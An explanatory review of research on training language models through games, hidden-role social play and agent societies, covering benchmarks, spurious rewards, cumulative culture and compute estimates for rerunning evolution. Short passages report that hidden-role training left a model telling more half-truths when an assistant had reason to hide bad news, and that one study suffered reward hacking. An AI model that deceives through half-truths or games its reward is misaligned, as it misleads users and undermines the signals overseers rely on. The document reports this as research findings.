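The two sides don't always have equal chances. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average of results, *b*, for each role in each game, and compares every new result, R, with it:

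b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the player's moves. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as about +0.6 for the first and +1.4 for the second. When the researchers removed the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

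The researchers tested several models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
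| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which their developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. They gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two models with further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4 per cent, which is most of the improvement. The model can hardly have learned that much mathematics from such a small game. It more likely had much of the ability already, and the training made it easier to use.

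Liu and colleagues think the games taught the model general habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games and 28 per cent of the solutions. The same habits evidently occur in both kinds of work, but that doesn't prove the model learned them from the games.

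An independent rerun did not reproduce SPIRAL's reported gain on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems. In the original experiment, the score rose from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with SPIRAL's official code, and it scored 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before training. The drop amounts to only two problems, and the rerun used two graphics processors instead of eight, but a gain of 19 points ought to be easier to reproduce.

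Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning reinforces a game-specific rule like "King beats Queen" just as much as it reinforces listing the cases and computing an expected value. They had GPT-4 judge how abstract the reasoning was in each game and gave more weight to games with abstract reasoning. Their model reached 60 per cent on AMC-23. But GPT-4's judgement also guided the training, so the result can't be credited to the games alone.

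### How much the games themselves add

SPIRAL used three games that people had written. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 more. Fixed code controls the rewards and hidden information, so a badly written game can't corrupt them. A second model writes the same game from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes.

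In the first stage of training, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and a smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model improves through self-play. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 benchmarks. The three kinds of teacher data contained equal amounts of text.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| GameSmith games with the reasoning removed | 28.8% |
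| Teacher playing SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Teacher solving non-game problems | 60.8% |
| Teacher playing GameSmith's games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

The full method gained 19.4 points, of which 17 came from imitating the larger model. Imitating the same teacher on non-game problems gained 15.3, so GameSmith's games added only 1.7 points more than ordinary problems. Self-play added the other 2.4 points, but only 0.2 when the researchers used SPIRAL's method of averaging results, which works poorly when the model rarely plays the same game twice. Most of the improvement therefore came from a stronger model's written reasoning, and whether that reasoning was about games mattered much less.

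One result does favour games. The game data contained no mathematics problems, yet raised the mathematics score from 32.5 to 45.7 per cent. The non-game data, 43 per cent of which was competition mathematics, raised it only to 40.6. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games involve arithmetic, such as adding up the value of a hand. Variety also helped, as it did with RLVE's puzzles. For the same number of recorded games, the average score rose from 59.1 per cent with four families of games to 63.5 with 23.

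About 1,000 recorded games gave almost the whole benefit, and adding more made no difference. A model that improves so much from so few examples is probably learning to use abilities it already has. The advantage of games over non-game problems varied between models. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct improved from 43.1 to 47.9 per cent with GameSmith's games, but to 53.7 per cent with the non-game problems.

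*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared games with other training subjects without using a teacher. After reinforcement learning on 100 game tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 63.48 per cent on Reasoning Gym, a separate collection of reasoning problems, and beat versions of the same model trained on mathematics or code. This is better evidence that games can be good training material. However, Reasoning Gym consists of generated puzzles, which may suit a model that has practised puzzles and arcade games.

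### Games with hidden roles

Supporters of agent societies are more interested in social skills than in skill at tic-tac-toe. Hidden-role games require social skills because players must infer from conversation who is secretly working against them. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves hide among six players, and the villagers try to vote them out.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three such games from a collection called SocialGym and kept three others for testing. The model first imitated the turns of winning players. It then practised with reinforcement learning, controlling one player while fixed copies of its earlier self controlled its teammates. The opponents were copies of a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. In the final tests, the model controlled a whole team.

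| Stage | Games won, trained | Games won, held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation helped only with the practised games, while reinforcement learning also helped with the held-out games. But the held-out games were also about hidden roles, so the new skill only had to carry over to similar games. He and colleagues also ranked their models on 17 games of five kinds. The improvement came from hidden-role games and, for two of three model sizes, from bargaining. Scores for the other kinds of game did not change significantly.

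The gain on held-out games was also fragile. When the researchers repeated the training, the model again won 81 per cent of the practised games, but its success on the held-out games rose to 51.4 per cent and then fell to 38.1, slightly below the untrained model's rate. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8 per cent on the held-out games. In the main run, further training raised success on the practised games to 85.6 per cent, while success on the held-out games fell to 44.7. The 54.4 per cent figure comes from the best point in the better of the two full runs, so it probably overstates what a developer should expect.

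Self-play, with one model controlling both teams, started well but collapsed after about 90 training steps, when the model began writing until it hit the length limit. Its best recorded score on held-out games before the collapse was 42.8 per cent. Training the model in one seat against a fixed opponent never collapsed. In SPIRAL's two-player games, however, self-play worked better than training against fixed opponents, because the model learned to exploit the fixed opponents' weaknesses. Self-play may be harder to keep stable when several players share each team.

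Some of what the model learned was specific to its opponent. Against a model it had never played, its success at finding hidden players rose from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent, but its success at staying hidden remained at 37.5 per cent. Training also changed how the model deceived outside the game. In conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news, it told fewer outright lies but more half-truths, and was no more truthful overall.

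Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that rewards for winning did not reliably teach models even the games themselves. They trained models on six games, with other language models as the other players. In Werewolf, the trained player's side won about 88 per cent of games at one point in training but only 38 per cent at the end. In Spyfall, where players question each other to expose a spy, the success rate hardly changed. The final result of a game, like any single score for a long task, gave the models little information about which statements and votes had helped.

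More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang et al. rewarded a model for working out which team each player belonged to, its accuracy in the game Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. He et al. may have succeeded with rewards for winning partly because their model had already imitated good players.

### From social play to mathematics

Two studies report that social training also improves models' performance in mathematics. In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated murder mysteries, in which characters question one another and vote on who did it. Scores in mathematics and instruction following typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 points, with smaller gains on tests of factual knowledge. The more complicated mystery setting helped more than the simple one.

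MARO is meant to identify which decisions helped, but its formula labels every action of a successful player as good and every action of an unsuccessful one as bad. Cai and colleagues also compared only one simple setting with one complicated one, and the two differed in how the story unfolded, whether the world was realistic, and whether the ending was fixed. The results are therefore weak support for the broader claim that richer social life produces better reasoning.

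In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They then tested the model alone and in two systems where several copies work on a question together.

| Setting | Before | After MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|
| Model working alone | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| Debate between copies | 72.5% | 76.0% |
| Cooperation between copies | 79.1% | 82.2% |

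When the model worked alone, about 1.7 points of its 2-point average gain across the seven tests came from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its score there rose from 39.8 to 52 per cent. But the untrained model had already scored 80.7 per cent on AQuA in the debate system, so its low score when working alone probably had more to do with how it presented its answers than with its mathematics.

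The gains in group work are more convincing evidence of transfer, because games and debates both require a model to identify its role. After training on tic-tac-toe, the model identified when it was the second player and had to defend. In a debate, it identified that it was on the opposing side and looked for a different answer. Yuan and colleagues also found fewer failures in which one copy ignored another or strayed from the task. Training on games may therefore improve models' ability to work together more than their mathematics.

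Researchers have also trained models on open conversation, where no rule decides who won. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every participant and reported that it became more empathetic and more willing to compromise. But GPT-5 both supplied the rewards and judged the results, and the researchers had trouble with reward hacking.

### Formatting, latent ability and small models

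Benchmark scores can rise without any new skill if a model learns to give its answer in the expected form. SPIRAL's results suggest that this contributed to its gains. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a program choosing moves at random, presumably because many of its moves were invalid. Its win rate at Pig Dice, a dice game, rose from 0.2 to 97.6 per cent after it practised only tic-tac-toe, which can't have taught it much about dice. An ordinary instruction-trained model also won 97.6 per cent of its Pig Dice games. Over six games it averaged 57.6 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent for the model trained on all three SPIRAL games.

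GameSmith's version without reasoning scored far below the untrained model, so learning where to put the answer can't explain the gains. But that version also taught the model to answer without thinking, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the other models mainly learned to write out a complete argument and finish with a clear answer.

A more serious objection comes from experiments on "spurious rewards", which are unrelated to whether an answer is right. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. If a Qwen model can improve this much from rewards that contain no information about mathematics, an improvement after playing poker doesn't show that it learned anything from poker.

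Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the usual prompt format probably made Qwen's starting score too low. Others think the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if its usual approach is good.

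Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that memorised tests can't be the whole explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2, an openly documented model. Random rewards did little for versions from early in pretraining, but could produce large gains once the model had begun a later stage with more carefully selected data. One of these later versions was trained on meaningless strings of text paired with instructions for solving a mathematics problem. Its accuracy rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent, but never exceeded 23 per cent when the instructions were left out.

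This makes latent ability a plausible explanation for much of SPIRAL's gain, and not only in Qwen models. A card game that calls for step-by-step reasoning might bring out an existing ability, much as those instructions did. Liu and colleagues found that training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse, and took this as evidence against the spurious-reward explanation. But the results of those games still depended on how the model played, so the rewards were not random.

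A further problem is that most of these experiments used models with 4 to 9 billion weights, which have more room to improve on school and competition mathematics than leading models do. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that learning from game searches raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6, but that a Qwen3-8B model allowed to reason at length was already near its ceiling. There may be more room to improve social skills. In He and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised scores on held-out games by 7 points for a model with 32 billion weights and by 4 points for one with 1.7 billion.

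### A control that could decide

To choose between these explanations, researchers could train three groups of copies of one model on the same games, changing only the rewards. The first group's rewards would depend on the true results of its games. In the second group, a coin toss would decide which player got +1 and which got −1. The third group would earn rewards only for making legal moves and stating them clearly.

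If the coin-toss group improved as much in mathematics as the group with true results, the gain would come from ability that was already there. If only the legal-move group kept up, formatting would be the better explanation. If the group with true results did clearly better than both, that would show that learning to win had helped. A fourth group, trained on non-game problems with the same compute, would show whether games had any advantage over other problems.

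The test would need models from several families, benchmarks newer than the models, and many repeated runs, because the effects of random rewards vary widely between runs. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5 to 57 per cent, but the average gain was 13.7 percentage points.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a similar control for logic problems. Qwen3-4B improved on other tasks when it was rewarded for correct answers, but not when it practised on the same problems with rewards unrelated to correctness, or when it was trained to imitate correct proofs. The same experiment with games would show whether rewards for winning also teach skills that carry over.

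Even a clear lead for true results might mean only that the model had become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers can check this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this with Absolute Zero, the system that sets itself programming tasks. The trained model did better with few attempts. With many, the original did slightly better, although that difference was not statistically significant. Greater reliability is useful, but supporters of agent societies expect interaction to create abilities that human text did not supply. To show that, the trained model would have to solve problems that the original almost never solves, even with many attempts.

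## Do societies of language-model agents accumulate knowledge?

A model that trains on card games or murder mysteries starts each one afresh. Supporters of agent societies hope that agents in a lasting one will instead build on what earlier agents worked out, as people do through culture. Researchers can measure whether this happens.

### A test for cumulative culture

New customs alone don't show that a society is learning. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, set a stricter test. Suppose there are G generations and each learns for a time T. The last generation then has to beat a single agent that learned alone for the whole period:

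score of generation G after time T > score of a lone agent after time G × T

The fifth agent in a line, after an hour of its own practice, would have to beat an agent that had practised for five hours.

The researchers tried this with small reinforcement learning agents, not language models. In three separate tasks, the agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a small grid in a hidden order, and find a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully observe. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often, until it had to act alone. It received no reward for imitation.

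The chains of agents passed the test on the digit and grid tasks. In one version of the digit task, the first generation with a predecessor to watch already beat a lone agent that had trained for as long as five generations. But some of the chains' advantage came from starting fresh, since lone agents tended to settle too early on a mediocre strategy and resetting part of their network also helped. Resetting and watching a predecessor worked best together. The evidence from the route task is weaker. In the main version, the lone agent meant to have the same total experience as the chain barely learned, so Cook and colleagues show only a lone agent trained on shorter episodes.

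The agents had to learn when to stop copying. In one version, they first practised alongside an artificial expert designed to make some mistakes. They relied too much on the expert if it was too accurate, and later generations improved less. If it was too erratic, the agents never learned to use what they saw.

### What gets lost between agents

Language-model agents can explain a discovery in words, which ought to make it easier to pass on. But conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so an agent can use what another agent tells it only while the words are in its *context*, the text the model can read at one time. Later agents can use a discovery only if someone stores it where they will read it, or if training builds it into the weights.

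Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge survives when agents pass it on in writing. The study used 56 small text worlds, each with hidden rules. An agent played one "life" in a world and wrote a note of at most 300 characters, and a new agent played the next life with only that note. After eight lives, Liu compared the chain of agents with a single agent that had played all eight lives and kept its full history.

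All six models did worse as a chain than as a lone agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the lone agent had after four lives, and for the other two it did as well as the lone agent had after two and a half or three. These chains therefore fail Cook and colleagues' test. The length limit doesn't explain the failure, because the designers fitted every world's rules into 300 characters, and agents given those notes nearly always succeeded.

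In one of Liu's worlds, an agent has to set dials correctly before pressing a button, and lamps show the right settings. The following invented trace shows how a discovery can get lost in such a world.

| Life | What happens | Note based on the last note and one life | Note based on a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp dim, dial at 2: success | "Dial 2 works" | "Dial 2 works" |
| 2 | Lamp bright, dial at 2: failure | "Dial 2 is unreliable" | "Dial 2 is unreliable" |
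| 3 | Lamp bright, dial at 3: success | "Use dial 3" | "Dim lamp means 2, bright means 3" |
| 4 | Lamp dim | The agent tries 3 and fails | The agent tries 2 and succeeds |

In the first column of notes, the fact that the lamp had been dim was lost by the third life because the first agent had no reason to mention the lamp. None of the agents made a foolish mistake. With a shared record, the third agent can compare all three lives and work out the rule.

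Liu ran the same comparison with real agents. The table gives the scores of one model, gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten worlds where its chain lost the most. Scores are out of 5.

| What the next agent receives | Average score in lives 5–8 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| No handover, one agent throughout | 4.24 |

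Letting the writer consult the record recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 points that the chain had lost (70 per cent). Asking the writer to keep a ledger of what was confirmed and what was still open made little difference. Over all 56 worlds, the chain lost only 0.64 points.

The notes preserved knowledge better than they added to it. If one of this model's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did so 89 per cent of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. The chain lost almost nothing in worlds that the lone agent solved within two lives. Stronger models lost most in harder worlds, so better models may not remove the problem. This is a problem for agent societies, which are supposed to accumulate discoveries that take more than one lifetime to make.

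Even with the full record, the chain mostly just matched the lone agent. For one of the three models tested this way, fresh agents given the record did slightly better than the agent that had gone through everything itself. The other two showed no clear difference. A good archive can replace one agent's long memory, but a society has to outperform a lone agent to be worth running.

### Copying and checking

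A society might do better if many agents explored at the same time and shared what they found. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested this with groups of five agents that each kept a *skill file* of written instructions for doing a task. Over 49 rounds, an agent could revise its own file or copy another agent's. The researchers counted every token the group used and compared the group with five agents that could not see one another's files.

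At equal cost, copying raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points for one model and 0.98 for the other, and neither gain was statistically significant. Agents did improve copied files and pass them on. But with GPT-OSS-120B, all five final files usually descended from a single early revision, whereas agents working alone ended with almost five separate lines of descent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had warned that easy copying could have this effect.

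At least part of the problem was how the agents decided when to copy. In a simpler task, where ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs, a hand-written rule for copying clearly beat learning alone. Three language models given the same chance to copy earned 30 to 52 per cent less per token than they did alone, although only the largest drop was clearly more than chance. With skill files, one model finished three points above its solo score when Jha and colleagues spread its chances to copy evenly over the run. Copying early helped less, probably because the other agents had not yet produced much worth copying.

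*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) adds strict checking and weight updates. Small models of different kinds solve mathematics problems, and a solution enters a shared memory only if every other model accepts it. The models then train on this memory. On four benchmarks, their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. The models also beat the best method for training a model on its own output by 2.9 to 6.5 points, though some of that lead may come from the extra compute that checking requires.

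Zhuang also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Models before training | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without weight updates | 45.5 |
| Without checking by other models | 37.8 |

The models kept less than a third of the gain without weight updates, and without checking they ended up worse than they started, much like the solvers that trained on their own unfiltered problems.

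### Simulated towns

The best-known societies of language-model agents had no such test of skill. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) put 25 agents in a virtual town for two simulated days. Each agent kept a written memory of what it had seen and drew general conclusions from it. The researchers gave one agent the idea to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 invited came. News evidently spread and stayed in the agents' memories, but the researchers had suggested the party and written the agents' biographies.

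Project Sid (2024), the Minecraft simulation that Robert Yang presented to neuroscientists, was much larger, with over 1,000 agents in some runs. Agents in one village took on different jobs, such as farming and guarding. In other runs they voted on a tax law and spread a joke religion, but the developers had supplied the law, the campaigners for and against it, and the religion's first priests. The underlying models' pretraining data also included text about villages, taxes and Minecraft. The agents may therefore have been reproducing patterns from that text, so their specialisation doesn't show that they had invented anything.

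*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a society with more lasting consequences. Its agents need food, have limited lifespans, can have offspring, and can leave texts that outlive them. In one run, notes about first meetings developed into proposals to work together, then into a detailed plan for sharing energy. In another, some agents posted orders to report to a "command hub", others replied with manifestos for freedom, and the orders later reappeared. Some agents also found their way and gathered food using path markers that another agent had left.

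These texts are better evidence of accumulation than a party invitation. However, a language model identified which texts descended from which, and a more elaborate plan for sharing food isn't necessarily more effective. Cook and colleagues' test would compare agents that joined late with an agent that had run alone for the same total time.

Shared text can sustain a culture even when the agents have no memory. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied three agents that kept no context between turns and had only messages and a shared text store that steadily decayed. The agents learned to manage the store and kept rewriting its contents, producing complex stories that continued to develop. This result also concerns culture, not skill at any outside task.

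Whether a useful norm takes hold can also depend on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. The better-performing half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

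### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, was a far larger example outside the laboratory. The site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). The paper also questions how valid the data are, given the site's novelty and speed.

Researchers disagree about how social the agents were. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for about a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for changes in agents' behaviour caused by sustained interaction rather than ordinary drift, and found no robust socialisation. These findings could both be true, because an agent that reads a community's posts before writing its own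 can match their style without changing in any lasting way. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity may be a superficial imitation of how people behave online.

It's also hard to know how much of the activity came from the agents, because people set them up and could instruct them. The security company Wiz called Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" in the title of a report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). None of these studies shows that agents became more capable by taking part.

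### Teams against one agent

A team of agents can do better than one agent just because it uses more compute. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time. If three such agents answer independently, their majority answer is correct 64.8 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore show that interaction helps only if a team beats independent attempts that use the same amount of compute.

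Many reported gains disappear under this comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single quick answer. In 53 of them, the team lost its advantage when the single model could make several attempts. Against baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. With the same number of tokens for reasoning, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best, except at the smallest budget, where no system could reason usefully. They explain this with a result from information theory. If C is everything the single agent can read, M is the messages that a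 team derives from it, and Y is the right answer, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising the material can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it reads, and models often don't when the text is long or cluttered. A team that divides up and filters the material may then do better.

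The argument also doesn't apply when each agent knows something the others don't. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations with groups of four agents. It compared each group with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of tokens, and counted the independent agents as right if any one of them was.

| Task and method | Group | Any independent agent |
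|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the whole question, agents debate | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| Facts split between agents, agents debate | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Facts split between agents, agents pass on their facts | 95.9% | 64.9% |

Passing on facts worked much better than debating, because agents in a debate shared conclusions they had drawn from incomplete evidence. But a single agent with all the facts and an equal budget scored 94.2 per cent, almost as much as the best group. Most of the group's advantage came from pooling facts that the researchers had split among the agents. Such divisions are common in real work, for example between companies or when there are more documents than one agent can read.

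The groups could also organise themselves. When each agent could read only one message but could transfer that right to another agent, copies of one model often let a single agent read everything, which raised accuracy by 18 points. The other five models rarely or never did this. The self-organised groups used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, and a short written plan gave better results with less than half the tokens.

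*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is broader, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and concludes that a structure that doesn't suit the task worsens performance. However, its budgets were only loosely matched. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the single agent averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 27.7 for a team with a central coordinator.

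### Faster work or a better model

Teams have a clearer advantage in speed. If a job has ten independent parts that each take an hour, ten agents can finish in about an hour, plus the time to divide the work and combine the results. They use at least as much compute as one agent would, and the model is no more capable afterwards.

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is trained to manage teams of this kind. Its Agent Swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Reinforcement learning taught the coordinating agent when to create sub-agents, with a measure that discourages it from creating them needlessly. This doesn't by itself mean that the sub-agents learned together. Using more agents also doesn't guarantee more speed. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi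 K2.5 had the most agents running at once, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Very large teams can still produce knowledge that lasts. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Later models can learn from the written solution, just as they learn from human mathematics. But it is unclear how much the agents gained from one another, because nobody has published a comparison with independent agents given the same compute.

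To get a better model from a team of agents, developers have to train on what the team produces. In a study by He and colleagues, four copies of a model with 9 billion weights proposed and reviewed plans for stacking blocks. A simulator picked out the valid plans, and the next generation trained on those. Over four generations, the group's success rate rose from 61 to 95 per cent. A single agent's first drafts also improved, from 37 to 63 per cent by the third generation, so the model itself had improved at the task. Part of the gain may have come from shorter reasoning, since the share of responses cut off by the length limit fell by half.

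The result was different when the facts were split between agents. After one round of training, the group scored 17.7 points higher on problems that its members could already solve alone. The members were no more accurate alone than before, so the gain came from better teamwork.

The improvement in block-stacking also slowed quickly. On fresh problems, the first three generations gained 29.5, 8.0 and 2.4 points over their predecessors. By then the group was close to a perfect score, so the slowdown may only mean the task had become too easy. A harder test would use problems that remain unsolved for many generations, and would compare the group with a single model that trains on its own checked answers with the same compute.

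## Can simulations be cheap and realistic enough?

A society whose agents build on earlier discoveries has to run for many simulated years, so its prospects depend partly on how much compute each year takes. The amount varies enormously between plans. Rerunning evolution would take far more compute than any computer can provide, while running a thousand language-model agents for a decade could take less than developers already use to train one model.

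### Repeating evolution

Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this could mean either that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design, whatever method engineers use, or that engineers could run an evolutionary process on fast enough computers. Only rerunning evolution needs a simulated world, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation that would take.

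Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate evolution by counting neurons, because an evolutionary program has to test each creature, and testing a creature means running its brain. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they add a factor of ten for other animals. Simulating one neuron for a second takes between 1 and 10¹⁰ operations, depending on the level of detail. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run these 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, though their lowest figure per neuron implies a lower bound of about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations a second.

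Engineers could skip much of this work. They don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and they could select directly for intelligence, whereas much of natural selection went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom think these shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and see no good way to choose between these figures. They also doubt that the simulated world would have to resemble nature. If it had to match real physics in microscopic detail, the simulation would need far too much computing power to be feasible.

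In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield instead estimates the energy required. He guesses that simulating and testing one creature with a human-sized brain would take 0.1 exajoules. Multiplying by a million for population, generations, other species and failed runs gives 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate. Both numbers are guesses, and the first is too high and the second too low. Current AI chips manage roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 0.1 exajoules is enough for 10²⁹ operations, a very generous allowance for one creature. But a million creatures is very few for an evolutionary history.

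### Whether Earth was lucky

All these estimates assume that evolution would produce intelligence again if someone reran it. Human existence may be weak evidence for that because of the selection effect Ngo described, in which intelligent beings always find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was. If intelligence arose on Earth only by extreme luck, engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets before it evolved on one.

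Whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. According to the *self-indication assumption*, people who find that they exist should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. By the same reasoning, we should strongly favour theories in which intelligence evolves easily, since these predict more observers like us. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from whichever observers exist. They then learn nothing about the coin from existing, and we learn nothing from human existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

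Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that observers would not be certain to find on a planet that had produced them by luck. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. Observers would always find that their own lineage became clever, but not necessarily that others did, so getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is probably not extraordinarily hard. The evidence doesn't cover the origin of neurons, which evolved only once, or the step from a clever animal to a human.

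Timing provides another clue. Suppose evolution had to get through *n* steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets where all the steps happened in time, the share that finished within a fraction *f* of the habitable period is

fⁿ

Humans appeared after roughly 80 per cent of Earth's habitable period. If our evolution required seven extremely unlikely steps, 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of the planets that completed them all would have done so at least this early. The share falls to about 1 per cent with 20 steps and about two in ten billion with 100. Our history therefore probably didn't contain hundreds of such steps. It could still have contained a few, and the formula doesn't limit how unlikely each of those was.

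Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't seriously weaken the evolutionary argument. That seems fair if the argument is only that engineers can design intelligence somehow. But it is little help to anyone who wants to rerun evolution, because they wouldn't have enough computing power even if Earth were a typical planet.

### From evolution to one lifetime

Ajeya Cotra made similar estimates in a 2020 forecast. As Epoch AI explains, she took the brain as proof that some amount of compute can train a general intelligence, then asked how much compute had "trained" it. One answer counts all the neural activity since the first neurons:

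10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Another estimate includes only the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra's figure for evolution, 10⁴¹, covers only the animals' nervous systems. A simulation would also have to compute the world they lived in, which could raise the total by many powers of ten. But Cotra meant the figure as an upper bound, since engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste.

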